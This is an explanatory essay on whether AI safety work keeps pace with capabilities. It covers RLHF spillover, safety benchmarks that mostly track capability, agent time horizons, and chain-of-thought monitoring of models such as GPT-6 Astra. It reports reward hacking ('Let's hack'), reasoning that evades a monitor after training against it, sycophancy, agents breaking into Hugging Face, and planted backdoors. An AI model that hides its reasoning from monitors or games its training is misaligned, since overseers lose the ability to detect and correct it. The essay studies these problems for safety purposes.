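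Given these cases, Nielsen recommends that independent people with varied views regularly re-evaluate whether a line of work is protective. He also wants more historical research on technologies that had surprising consequences. Some technologies are still easy to judge as protective, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft. Markets tend to supply this kind of safety because the danger to customers is immediate and obvious. After early crashes ruined the reputation of the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. Markets do much worse when harm falls on third parties, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure, so deliberate support is likely to add most there.

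### When safety research makes AI more capable

A safety project may bring forward the danger it aims to reduce. This capability spillover does not by itself make the project harmful. Suppose the project makes a countermeasure arrive c weeks earlier and the dangerous capability d weeks earlier. If the capability was going to arrive first, the exposure window between the two arrivals changes by d − c weeks, so the project shortens it only if c is larger than d.

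The best-known dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers highly. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends his decision to work on the method between 2017 and 2020. He believed that the simplest plausible alignment strategies involved having people evaluate an AI's actions, then training the AI to take actions that they rated highly.

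Christiano expected simple versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to run into difficulties, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action and because an AI might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He also disagreed that every improvement in RLHF counts as progress on alignment.

RLHF helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell. A model that has only learned to continue text may ramble or produce offensive remarks when someone asks it a question. RLHF gave developers a flexible way to train it to respond as customers wanted. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

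In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that this was only 2–5% of the $200–500 billion that the critic thought the world was investing in AI in 2023. He guessed that an increase of that size might bring forward artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by one or two weeks, and by less than one week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have caused a total delay of one to four weeks. The critic thought that the extra money was aimed more directly at general intelligence than most AI spending was, so it should perhaps count three to five times as much. ChatGPT might also, with a lower probability,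 have greatly intensified the race between companies.

Christiano and the critic disagreed most about what would have happened without RLHF research. Christiano thought that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well for ChatGPT, and that the team that built it would have adopted RLHF or something equally good anyway. He had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained without full RLHF and its successor trained with it. These suggested real but modest gains, though the models may have differed in other ways. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, whose aggressive replies seemed to make it unviable as a product. If Microsoft had used the best alternative to RLHF, the chatbot's failure would show that RLHF mattered a great deal commercially. However, the claim that Microsoft had used it was based on an outsider's guess.

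Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could have had no net benefit either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that most work in science and engineering has its effect by making things happen sooner. On that view, the relevant comparison is between c and d. Even if the whole effect of ChatGPT counts against RLHF research, his figures imply that the research narrowed the window if it brought adequate alignment methods forward by more than about a month. With the critic's multiplier, the threshold is several months. That safety gain is much harder to estimate than the growth in investment.

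Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would at best have created an "overhang", unused capability that someone could later release all at once. One reader objected that developers could still choose not to rush. The overhang argument for RLHF research is therefore stronger if one expects developers to use any capability as soon as they can.

Publishing interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could also advance capabilities. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines Hungry Hungry Hippos, a language model design that drew on interpretability findings. Researchers had found parts of language models, called induction heads, that look for an earlier occurrence of a word and repeat what followed it. The designers of Hungry Hungry Hippos tested alternative designs on this kind of recall, found them weak and built a component to improve it. The case study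 concludes that the work would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, but still argues from this example that most good interpretability research should be shared in less risky ways than open publication.

A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* doubts that the field is especially likely to increase capabilities. On this view, researchers in any field should withhold a result they strongly suspect will increase capabilities, just as physicists once withheld findings that could help build a nuclear bomb. Defenders of open publication have challenged critics to name a major advance that depended on interpretability. Hungry Hungry Hippos is a weak example if, even according to the case study, it was likely to have little effect. Secrecy also slows safety research, because fewer people can use or check the results. The case for withholding a specific dangerous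 finding is therefore stronger than the case for secrecy across the whole field.

### Four questions for a candidate technology

The disputed cases suggest four questions to ask before speeding up a technology. Who gains from it, and could its owner deny it to others? Would it work before the danger it addresses arrives, and before any danger it brings forward? Could someone repurpose it for harm? And would it be harmful if an adversary had it too? Forethought gives an example in which an adversary's access is welcome. If the United States and a rival both have AI that can find mutually beneficial treaties, each benefits from the other having it.

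Indoor air filtering does well on all four criteria. It protects everyone in a building from airborne disease, natural or engineered. The equipment already exists, so the main delay is installation. It has little offensive use, and a rival country's filters are mostly good for everyone because they slow the spread of disease across borders. An attacker with well-filtered buildings might feel safer releasing a pathogen, but only slightly, because filters give partial protection and only indoors.

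Automated alignment research is harder to judge. AI developers would gain first, and the public would gain only if developers used the results to make their systems safer. It would arrive at about the same time as automated capability research, because an agent that can design experiments, write training code and analyse results for one purpose can do so for the other. Sharing it with an adversary could help that adversary align its AI and avoid accidents, but faster research could also make the adversary more powerful. Whether to speed it up therefore depends largely on how developers would divide the agents' time between safety and capabilities.

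### Can a rule single out AI that does AI research?

A reader of the Forethought note objected that it would be difficult to clearly separate AI that can meaningfully do AI research on its own from AI that can't. For example, a model that writes excellent software for a bank can probably also write software for training other models, even if its developer never intended that use.

Forethought compares the problem to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law can specify every condition under which it occurs. It also expects only a handful of companies to carry out training runs large enough to fall under the rule. Inspectors could therefore test a model's capabilities at regular intervals during training, or work inside the company. Companies would have little reason to cheat if they faced severe penalties and could still make large profits from other kinds of AI.

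Fraud is an imperfect comparison because courts usually judge it after it has happened and can often order compensation, whereas a rule on automated AI research would have to work before the capability spread. Forethought considers two versions of such a rule. One would require companies to get permission before a large training run, which fits this need better. The other would only make it illegal to build a large model that meaningfully improves the automation of AI research. Forethought considers this version less restrictive but riskier. This version would also leave a company that trains a better programming model unsure whether it had broken the law.

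The computing threshold may not last either. Buterin makes this criticism of SB 1047, a proposed California law that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon reported training a highly capable model, V3, for about $6 million. Other developers had begun to shift spending from training to the computation a model uses while it answers. Even if the threshold held, third parties might further train a permitted model to do prohibited work. Forethought accepts that this problem might be too hard to solve.

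Buterin's proposed temporary cut in computing power would apply whatever the chips were doing, so no one would have to define AI research. But it would also slow the forecasting tools, automated patching and alignment research that depend on those chips. A narrow rule would leave more room for protective work, but regulators would have to judge what each new model could do. Forethought thinks the benefits of helpful AI could justify accepting slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities.

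## How can one tell whether safety is gaining on capability?

Anyone who prioritizes protective technology needs a way to check whether it is catching up with AI capabilities. Rising scores across successive models on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, are not enough to show this, because scores can rise with general capability alone.

Planning for robots shows how this happens. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, asked 23 language models to plan tasks such as putting down a knife while a child is nearby. A plan that leaves the knife on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, whereas a plan that puts it in a drawer is safe. A program checks each plan against danger conditions that the model never sees. Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks for which the plan achieves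 the goal. Safety intention (SI) is the share in which the model avoids danger, whether or not its plan would work. The safety score (S) counts only plans that achieve the goal safely. Across the 23 models, the three were related almost exactly by

S ≈ F × SI

Suppose a small model has a feasibility of 20% and a safety intention of 45%. Its safety score, the product of the two, is 9%. A larger model with a feasibility of 90% and a safety intention of 50% scores 45%. The safety score is five times higher, although the larger model avoids danger only slightly more often. If its safety intention had stayed at 45%, the score would still have reached 40.5%.

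The real models followed this pattern. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with gains of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility, 12.0 in safety and only 4.5 in safety intention. Three proprietary models that reason before answering scored 71–81% on safety intention, compared with 38–57% for the open models. Large gains in avoiding danger are therefore possible, but one cannot distinguish them from gains in planning using the safety score alone.

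### Comparing safety scores with general capability

Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a statistical check for benchmarks that make safetywashing easy. They collected the scores of m models on b capability benchmarks in a matrix B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. For language models, they used 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate the analysis.

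The next step was principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This combination is the first principal component, PC₁, and each model's position on it is its capability score:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Ren and colleagues applied the method separately to 27 base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. The single score accounted for 78.3% of the variance in benchmark results among base models and 70.8% among chat models.

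Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is the benchmark's capabilities correlation. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The following scores are invented, with ranks in brackets.

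| Model | Capability score | Safety test X | Safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 (1) | 40 (1) | 62 (4) |
| B | −1 (2) | 52 (3) | 35 (1) |
| C | 0 (3) | 48 (2) | 70 (5) |
| D | 2 (4) | 71 (5) | 58 (3) |
| E | 3 (5) | 69 (4) | 41 (2) |

For test X, the squared rank differences are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. They add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For test Y, they are 9, 1, 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 24, so ρ = 1 − 144/120 = −0.2. A rising score on X may reflect little more than an increase in models' capabilities.

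Ren and colleagues write the correlations as percentages and treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average among chat models.

| What the benchmark tests in chat models | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% |
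| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 81.2% |
| Hard questions for research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA 77.7%, QuALITY 88.8% |
| Resistance to older attacks, such as misleading wording | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5% |
| Social bias | Discrim-Eval 33.2%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, ambiguous BBQ questions −37.3% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards | GCG −28.4%, human-written −31.4%, TAP −42.8% |
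| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI −49.9% |
| Resistance to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | Chemical −81.1%, cyber −86.0%, biological −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks were closely related to capability. The results for weapons are almost true by definition, since a model's dangerous knowledge grows with its general knowledge. The result for sycophancy was less predictable, with more capable chat models agreeing with users' mistakes more often.

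The choice of scoring method can make a gain in capability look like a gain in safety. One example is calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a second term to the calibration error. That term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the second looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that, among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

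The BBQ bias test has a similar problem. Its ambiguous questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so they test whether a model falls back on a stereotype. A second set supplies the missing facts and mostly tests reading comprehension, with a capabilities correlation of 76.8%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on that second set as a measure of safety.

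### The 2026 audit of tests for agents

Ren and colleagues studied models that answer questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to support a conclusion.

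For general knowledge, they used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA, which also appears in Ren and colleagues' results as a benchmark for safety research.

R-Judge's main score turned out to be easy to obtain without any judgement. The score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the records labelled unsafe really are) with recall (how many of the unsafe records the model catches). A program that labels everything unsafe has perfect recall, and because 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527. Its F1 is therefore

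2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

The constant answer beat five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the harmless records but missed more of the unsafe ones, and it scored 0.702, barely more than the constant answer.

Whether R-Judge tracks general knowledge depends on how one scores the same set of answers.

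| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy (average success on safe and unsafe records) | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity (success on safe records only) | 0.16 | 0.07 |

AgentHarm can have the opposite problem to the robot test, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable models, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 that completed the three main benchmarks. It also labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect an inability to finish the tasks.

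Wang and colleagues also compared general knowledge with results on other tests. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. It had a correlation of −0.44 with safety in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, so the more knowledgeable of the 21 models tested tended to behave less safely. When they tested 19 more models, this second correlation weakened to −0.16 across all 40 and was 0.07 among the new ones.

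Other early correlations also weakened with more models. Specificity on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU in the first nine models and 0.16 in 20. Specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64 in seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 in 18.

Such changes are common in small samples. Even if two rankings are unrelated, their correlation varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n models. About 95% of chance results fall within two standard deviations of zero, which is roughly ±0.8 for seven models, ±0.44 for 21 and ±0.31 for 40. The original correlation of −0.44 was at the edge of the range for 21 models. The audit also does not show that the link has disappeared in newer models, because the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to 0.78, which includes zero.

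By the same rule, the limits for Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models are about ±0.39. Their correlations of around 0.8 are far outside these limits, but those for social bias and two of the three jailbreak tests are within them, so even the direction of these correlations is uncertain. The true limits are probably wider, because models from one company share data and training methods and so are not independent.

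### Does safety follow capability in newer models?

In most comparisons from late 2025 and 2026, more capable models were not generally safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and user ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared models of different sizes within each family. Larger models resisted attacks better in the Gemma family but less well in the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families.

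A correlation between capability and safety may have another cause. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model scored higher on MMLU, with a correlation of −0.47. But some models do better than others overall, and most do better in English. After subtracting each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03.

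Training method seems to affect a model's safety more than size does. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes in two ways. With a standard method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, larger models gave harmful answers much more often. When training introduced the examples in stages, the rate on unfamiliar requests stayed between 2% and 8% at every size. The experiment used only one training run per setting. *aiXamine* (2026) likewise found that models built on the same base could differ greatly in safety after different training.

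Sycophancy may be changing too. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemini 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, with average scores of 1.94 and 1.71. In the next generation both scores fell, and Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash, at 1.46 against 1.53. The negative correlation that Ren and colleagues found for sycophancy may therefore reflect how companies trained models at the time.

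The answer also depends on which models one compares. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tested 15 models on requests for advice from people with few options, such as a stateless person whom the police might detain. An automated judge scored the advice from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether the person could follow the advice (3.63 versus 2.92), but slightly lower on safety (2.86 versus 2.95). Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety does not follow capability.

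Their published scores support this only for the stronger models. The rank correlation between safety and overall quality, which does not include safety, is close to 0.9 across all 15 models but close to 0.1 among the eight best. The four weakest models all give much less safe advice than the rest. Competence and safety therefore seem to improve together up to a certain level, above which they are almost unrelated. This matches *aiXamine*, which found that models below a minimum size may be unable to learn complex safety behaviour, and that further growth brings diminishing returns.

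Another approach is to measure how much work it takes to make a model safe. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models the effort needed to hold a given risk r to a fixed level as

B = aN^α

where N is the size or capability of the model, and a and α are constants for that risk and training method. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, the work gets easier to afford when α is below 1 and harder when it is above 1. In existing data on defending small text classifiers against attacks, α was 0.60. A classifier ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computing power for its defence.

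In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models, Canale estimated an α of −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated preferences. Both estimates are encouraging, although the effort grew faster among the larger models. The estimate for sycophancy was 0.89, too uncertain to tell whether it is above or below 1. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Safety training done without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove the backdoor at four of five model sizes. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, so the pilot provides little evidence about the most advanced systems. A safety budget can also fall behind while most risks are getting easier to handle, because the fastest-growing burden eventually dominates the total.

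Even an accurate safety score may measure a company's filters rather than its model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) because their companies' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Such a filter protects the public, but the score doesn't show how the model would behave without it.

Combining tests can also hide differences. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared the average of nine existing safety tests with a new test of whether models refuse freshly written harmful requests, and found almost no correlation (−0.044). The existing refusal tests agreed with the new one, but the average also included content-moderation tests, on which models that refuse a lot scored badly because they produced little text to flag.

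### What high and low correlations are worth

A safety property can be important even when it correlates strongly with capabilities. People benefit from truthful answers and from a household robot that completes more tasks safely, whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues conclude that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and scores on it rise with capability, future models will probably improve on it anyway, so safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will remain. This conclusion depends on the correlation lasting, and the results on sycophancy suggest that such correlations can change.

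A correlation between capability and scores on a safety benchmark also doesn't show what causes it. Companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training. Their models would then be more capable and safer, and the benchmark would look like a test of capability even if its scores rose because of safety work. An experiment that applies a safety method to one model and measures safety and capability before and after would avoid this problem. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant this way, but point out that researchers have often stopped following such norms once a benchmark became popular.

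A low correlation does not guarantee quality, as Ren and colleagues stress. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of about zero. On R-Judge, specificity was the score least related to general knowledge, but a program that labels every record safe would get a perfect specificity of 1.

A better way to track differential progress is to measure how far a new model's safety exceeds what its capability would predict. Suppose that across existing models, each extra point of capability goes with 4 extra points on a safety test. A new model that gains 2 points of capability would then be expected to gain 8 points of safety. If it gains 11, the extra 3 may be differential safety progress, provided that the test is sound and the gap is larger than the usual scatter between models.

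### Measures outside benchmarks

Benchmarks cannot show how much effort goes into safety or whether anyone uses the results. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. The ones below could help compare safety with capabilities.

| Metric | Use for comparing safety and capabilities | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Compare improvement on safety tasks with improvement on capability tasks | Existing tests mostly cover software engineering |
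| Trials of people, AI systems and mixed teams | Make the same comparison with people involved | Expensive, and participants' skills vary |
| Surveys of company staff | Compare productivity gains in safety teams and in teams that train models | Relies on people's own estimates |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | Shows how fast capabilities become cheaper | Needs a matching measure for safety |
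| Number and performance of researchers | Could show the staff available for safety, if companies report it by team | Staff numbers do not show results |
| Division of computing power among research activities | Could show safety's share, if companies separate it | Companies would need a common way to classify their work |

The other eight metrics mainly cover how far companies have automated their research and how well people can still oversee it. They include how often monitoring catches an AI system that has been told to sabotage research, and how many real sabotage attempts occur. Chan and colleagues define the metrics but give no figures for them. They recommend that companies start recording staff numbers and how they divide computing power, and that outside groups estimate both from public sources.

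The best-known figure for research effort comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The estimate is now more than two years old, and it leaves out work that companies don't publish.

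Changes in safety's share of AI research are more informative than its level. If the number of AI papers doubles while safety's share rises from 2% to 3%, the number of safety papers triples and the number of other papers almost doubles. Safety research is growing faster, although 97% of papers are still about something else. But the count depends on what qualifies as safety research. Ren and colleagues complain that people often apply the label because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote the paper, so a rising share could itself be safetywashing.

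The most direct measure is the length of the exposure window in months. Calculating it requires choosing a test that marks the arrival of the capability and a level of use at which the safeguard counts as working. Suppose a model first passes the test in January, researchers publish a safeguard in April, and most of the people at risk have it by the following January. Counting only to publication would give a window of three months, even though the safeguard took twelve months to reach most of the people at risk.

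Safety can lose ground even when the time between a capability's appearance and its safeguard's arrival stays constant. If that window is six months, a capability that doubles every 12 months grows to about 1.4 times its starting level before the safeguard arrives. If the capability doubles every four months, it grows to 2.8 times its starting level.

It is easy to leave out capabilities that still have no safeguard when averaging how long safeguards take to arrive. Suppose three dangerous capabilities received safeguards after 6, 8 and 10 months, and a fourth has gone 20 months without one. The average for the first three is 8 months, but the average for all four will be at least 11, and that minimum rises until the fourth gets a safeguard.

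## Is the ability to inspect AI agents keeping up with what agents can do?

The best-known measure of AI agents' capability is the length of the tasks they can complete. The matching safeguard is inspectability, meaning how much people can find out about what an AI system is doing, why, and what it would do in other situations. Inspectability has no single measure, so judging it requires separate evidence about the main ways to inspect an agent: reading the reasoning it writes out, examining the activity inside its network, and testing its behaviour.

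### How long a task can agents complete?

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this figure for leading models. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

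p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the chance is 80% when t is a quarter of h. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, so a reviewer may receive two days' worth of work in a few hours.

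In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks to estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested about 13 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, reached at least 16 hours. The horizon had therefore doubled at least four times, or about once every three months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, had found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

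The 60-minute figure predates March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The fix lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, growth offsets a 20% cut in less than six weeks, so the correction hardly affects the trend.

A more serious problem is that METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for that model therefore had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and some of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may be a statistical artefact. As of mid-August, METR had not added a model to its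 tracker since Mythos Preview in May.

METR's newest evidence comes from inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that its index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

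Records of everyday work give much shorter horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 about tasks inside their own companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while experts who know the work may be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50% success rate is a poor guide to reliability.

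These objections weaken forecasts that AI will soon replace programmers, but they do less to weaken the case for inspection. An agent that fails half of its long tasks still produces hours of work that someone has to check, and the failed tasks may need the closest checking.

Agents also work in large numbers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute per item, a person would need almost 1,200 hours to read them, or about 29 working weeks. At this scale, an AI model has to do the first reading and pass suspicious cases to people. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes OpenAI's statement that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would probably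 have caught the activity if it had been running.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and government called this a new opportunity for safety and warned that it could be fragile.

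The argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To produce each token, it passes information once through a fixed stack of layers, from earlier to later. A later layer's result can reach the earlier layers only if the model writes it down and reads it again. The model therefore has to use the text for long chains of reasoning, much as a person needs paper for long multiplication. Because models learn from human writing, people can usually understand what the models write.

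Models also tend to write down their reasoning when they don't need to. For example, models that exploited a flaw in their training have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable than the need to write reasoning down, because a model can lose the tendency without losing any ability.

According to Davies and Bearman, monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while five conditions hold. The model must need to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, people must be able to read that reasoning, and it must reflect the computation that led to the answer. The monitor must also recognise harm in the reasoning, and the reasoning must reveal more than the agent's actions do.

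Training can break the third condition. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader also reads the model's reasoning and deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can score higher either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor led to reasoning that the monitor missed.

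Developers can avoid this pressure by hiding the reasoning from the grader and scoring only the final answer or action. Training then doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent, so the reasoning remains useful as evidence. But training that makes answers look good may still change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Developers may also reward short reasoning to save money, which can cut out steps that a monitor needs. Korbak and colleagues accept that grading the reasoning might sometimes be worthwhile, since it could teach models to reason more safely.

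The most detailed test of these ideas concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the measurements. A monitor answered a question about what the agent had done after seeing only the agent's reasoning, only its actions, or the full record. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while a monitor that flags everything scores zero. This avoids the weakness of R-Judge's main score.

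The monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths when it could read only the reasoning. It also generally did worse on Astra when it read the full record, but it did better on Astra when it read only the actions. Most of the drop occurred because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed when Astra's reasoning was longer, but it persisted in a few tests. In one set of health questions, OpenAI added information that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning justified them on apparently independent grounds. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* describes a similar pattern in other research, in which monitoring worked less well when a hint mainly affected the final answer than when extra information shaped the steps before it.

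Two further measurements suggest why Astra is harder to monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any reasoning. OpenAI and the institute tested how well models could follow arbitrary instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A model with more control over its reasoning might be better at hiding things in it.

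| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about reasoning followed, OpenAI's test (reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about reasoning followed, UK institute's test | 48% | 93% |

The first result is the most direct challenge to the necessity argument. The institute cautions that its estimate may be too high if some of the problems had appeared in Astra's training. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and found a similar figure, probably 15–40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that the horizon without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra may therefore be about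 three years ahead of their forecast.

If the total horizon grows faster than this hidden horizon, a larger share of an agent's hardest work has to pass through the text, where it remains visible. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the hidden horizon grew more than eightfold within a few months. At one doubling every four months, the total horizon would take about a year to grow as much. This suggests that the visible share is shrinking, though the comparison is rough because one horizon is based on mathematics and the other mostly on software.

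Astra's results also suggest that hiding a model's reasoning from graders is not enough to stop the model from gaining control over it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's reasoning, but the model's control over its reasoning still increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not established why. Press reports suggested that Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and so needs to write out less of its reasoning. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this, but it is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the increase in control.

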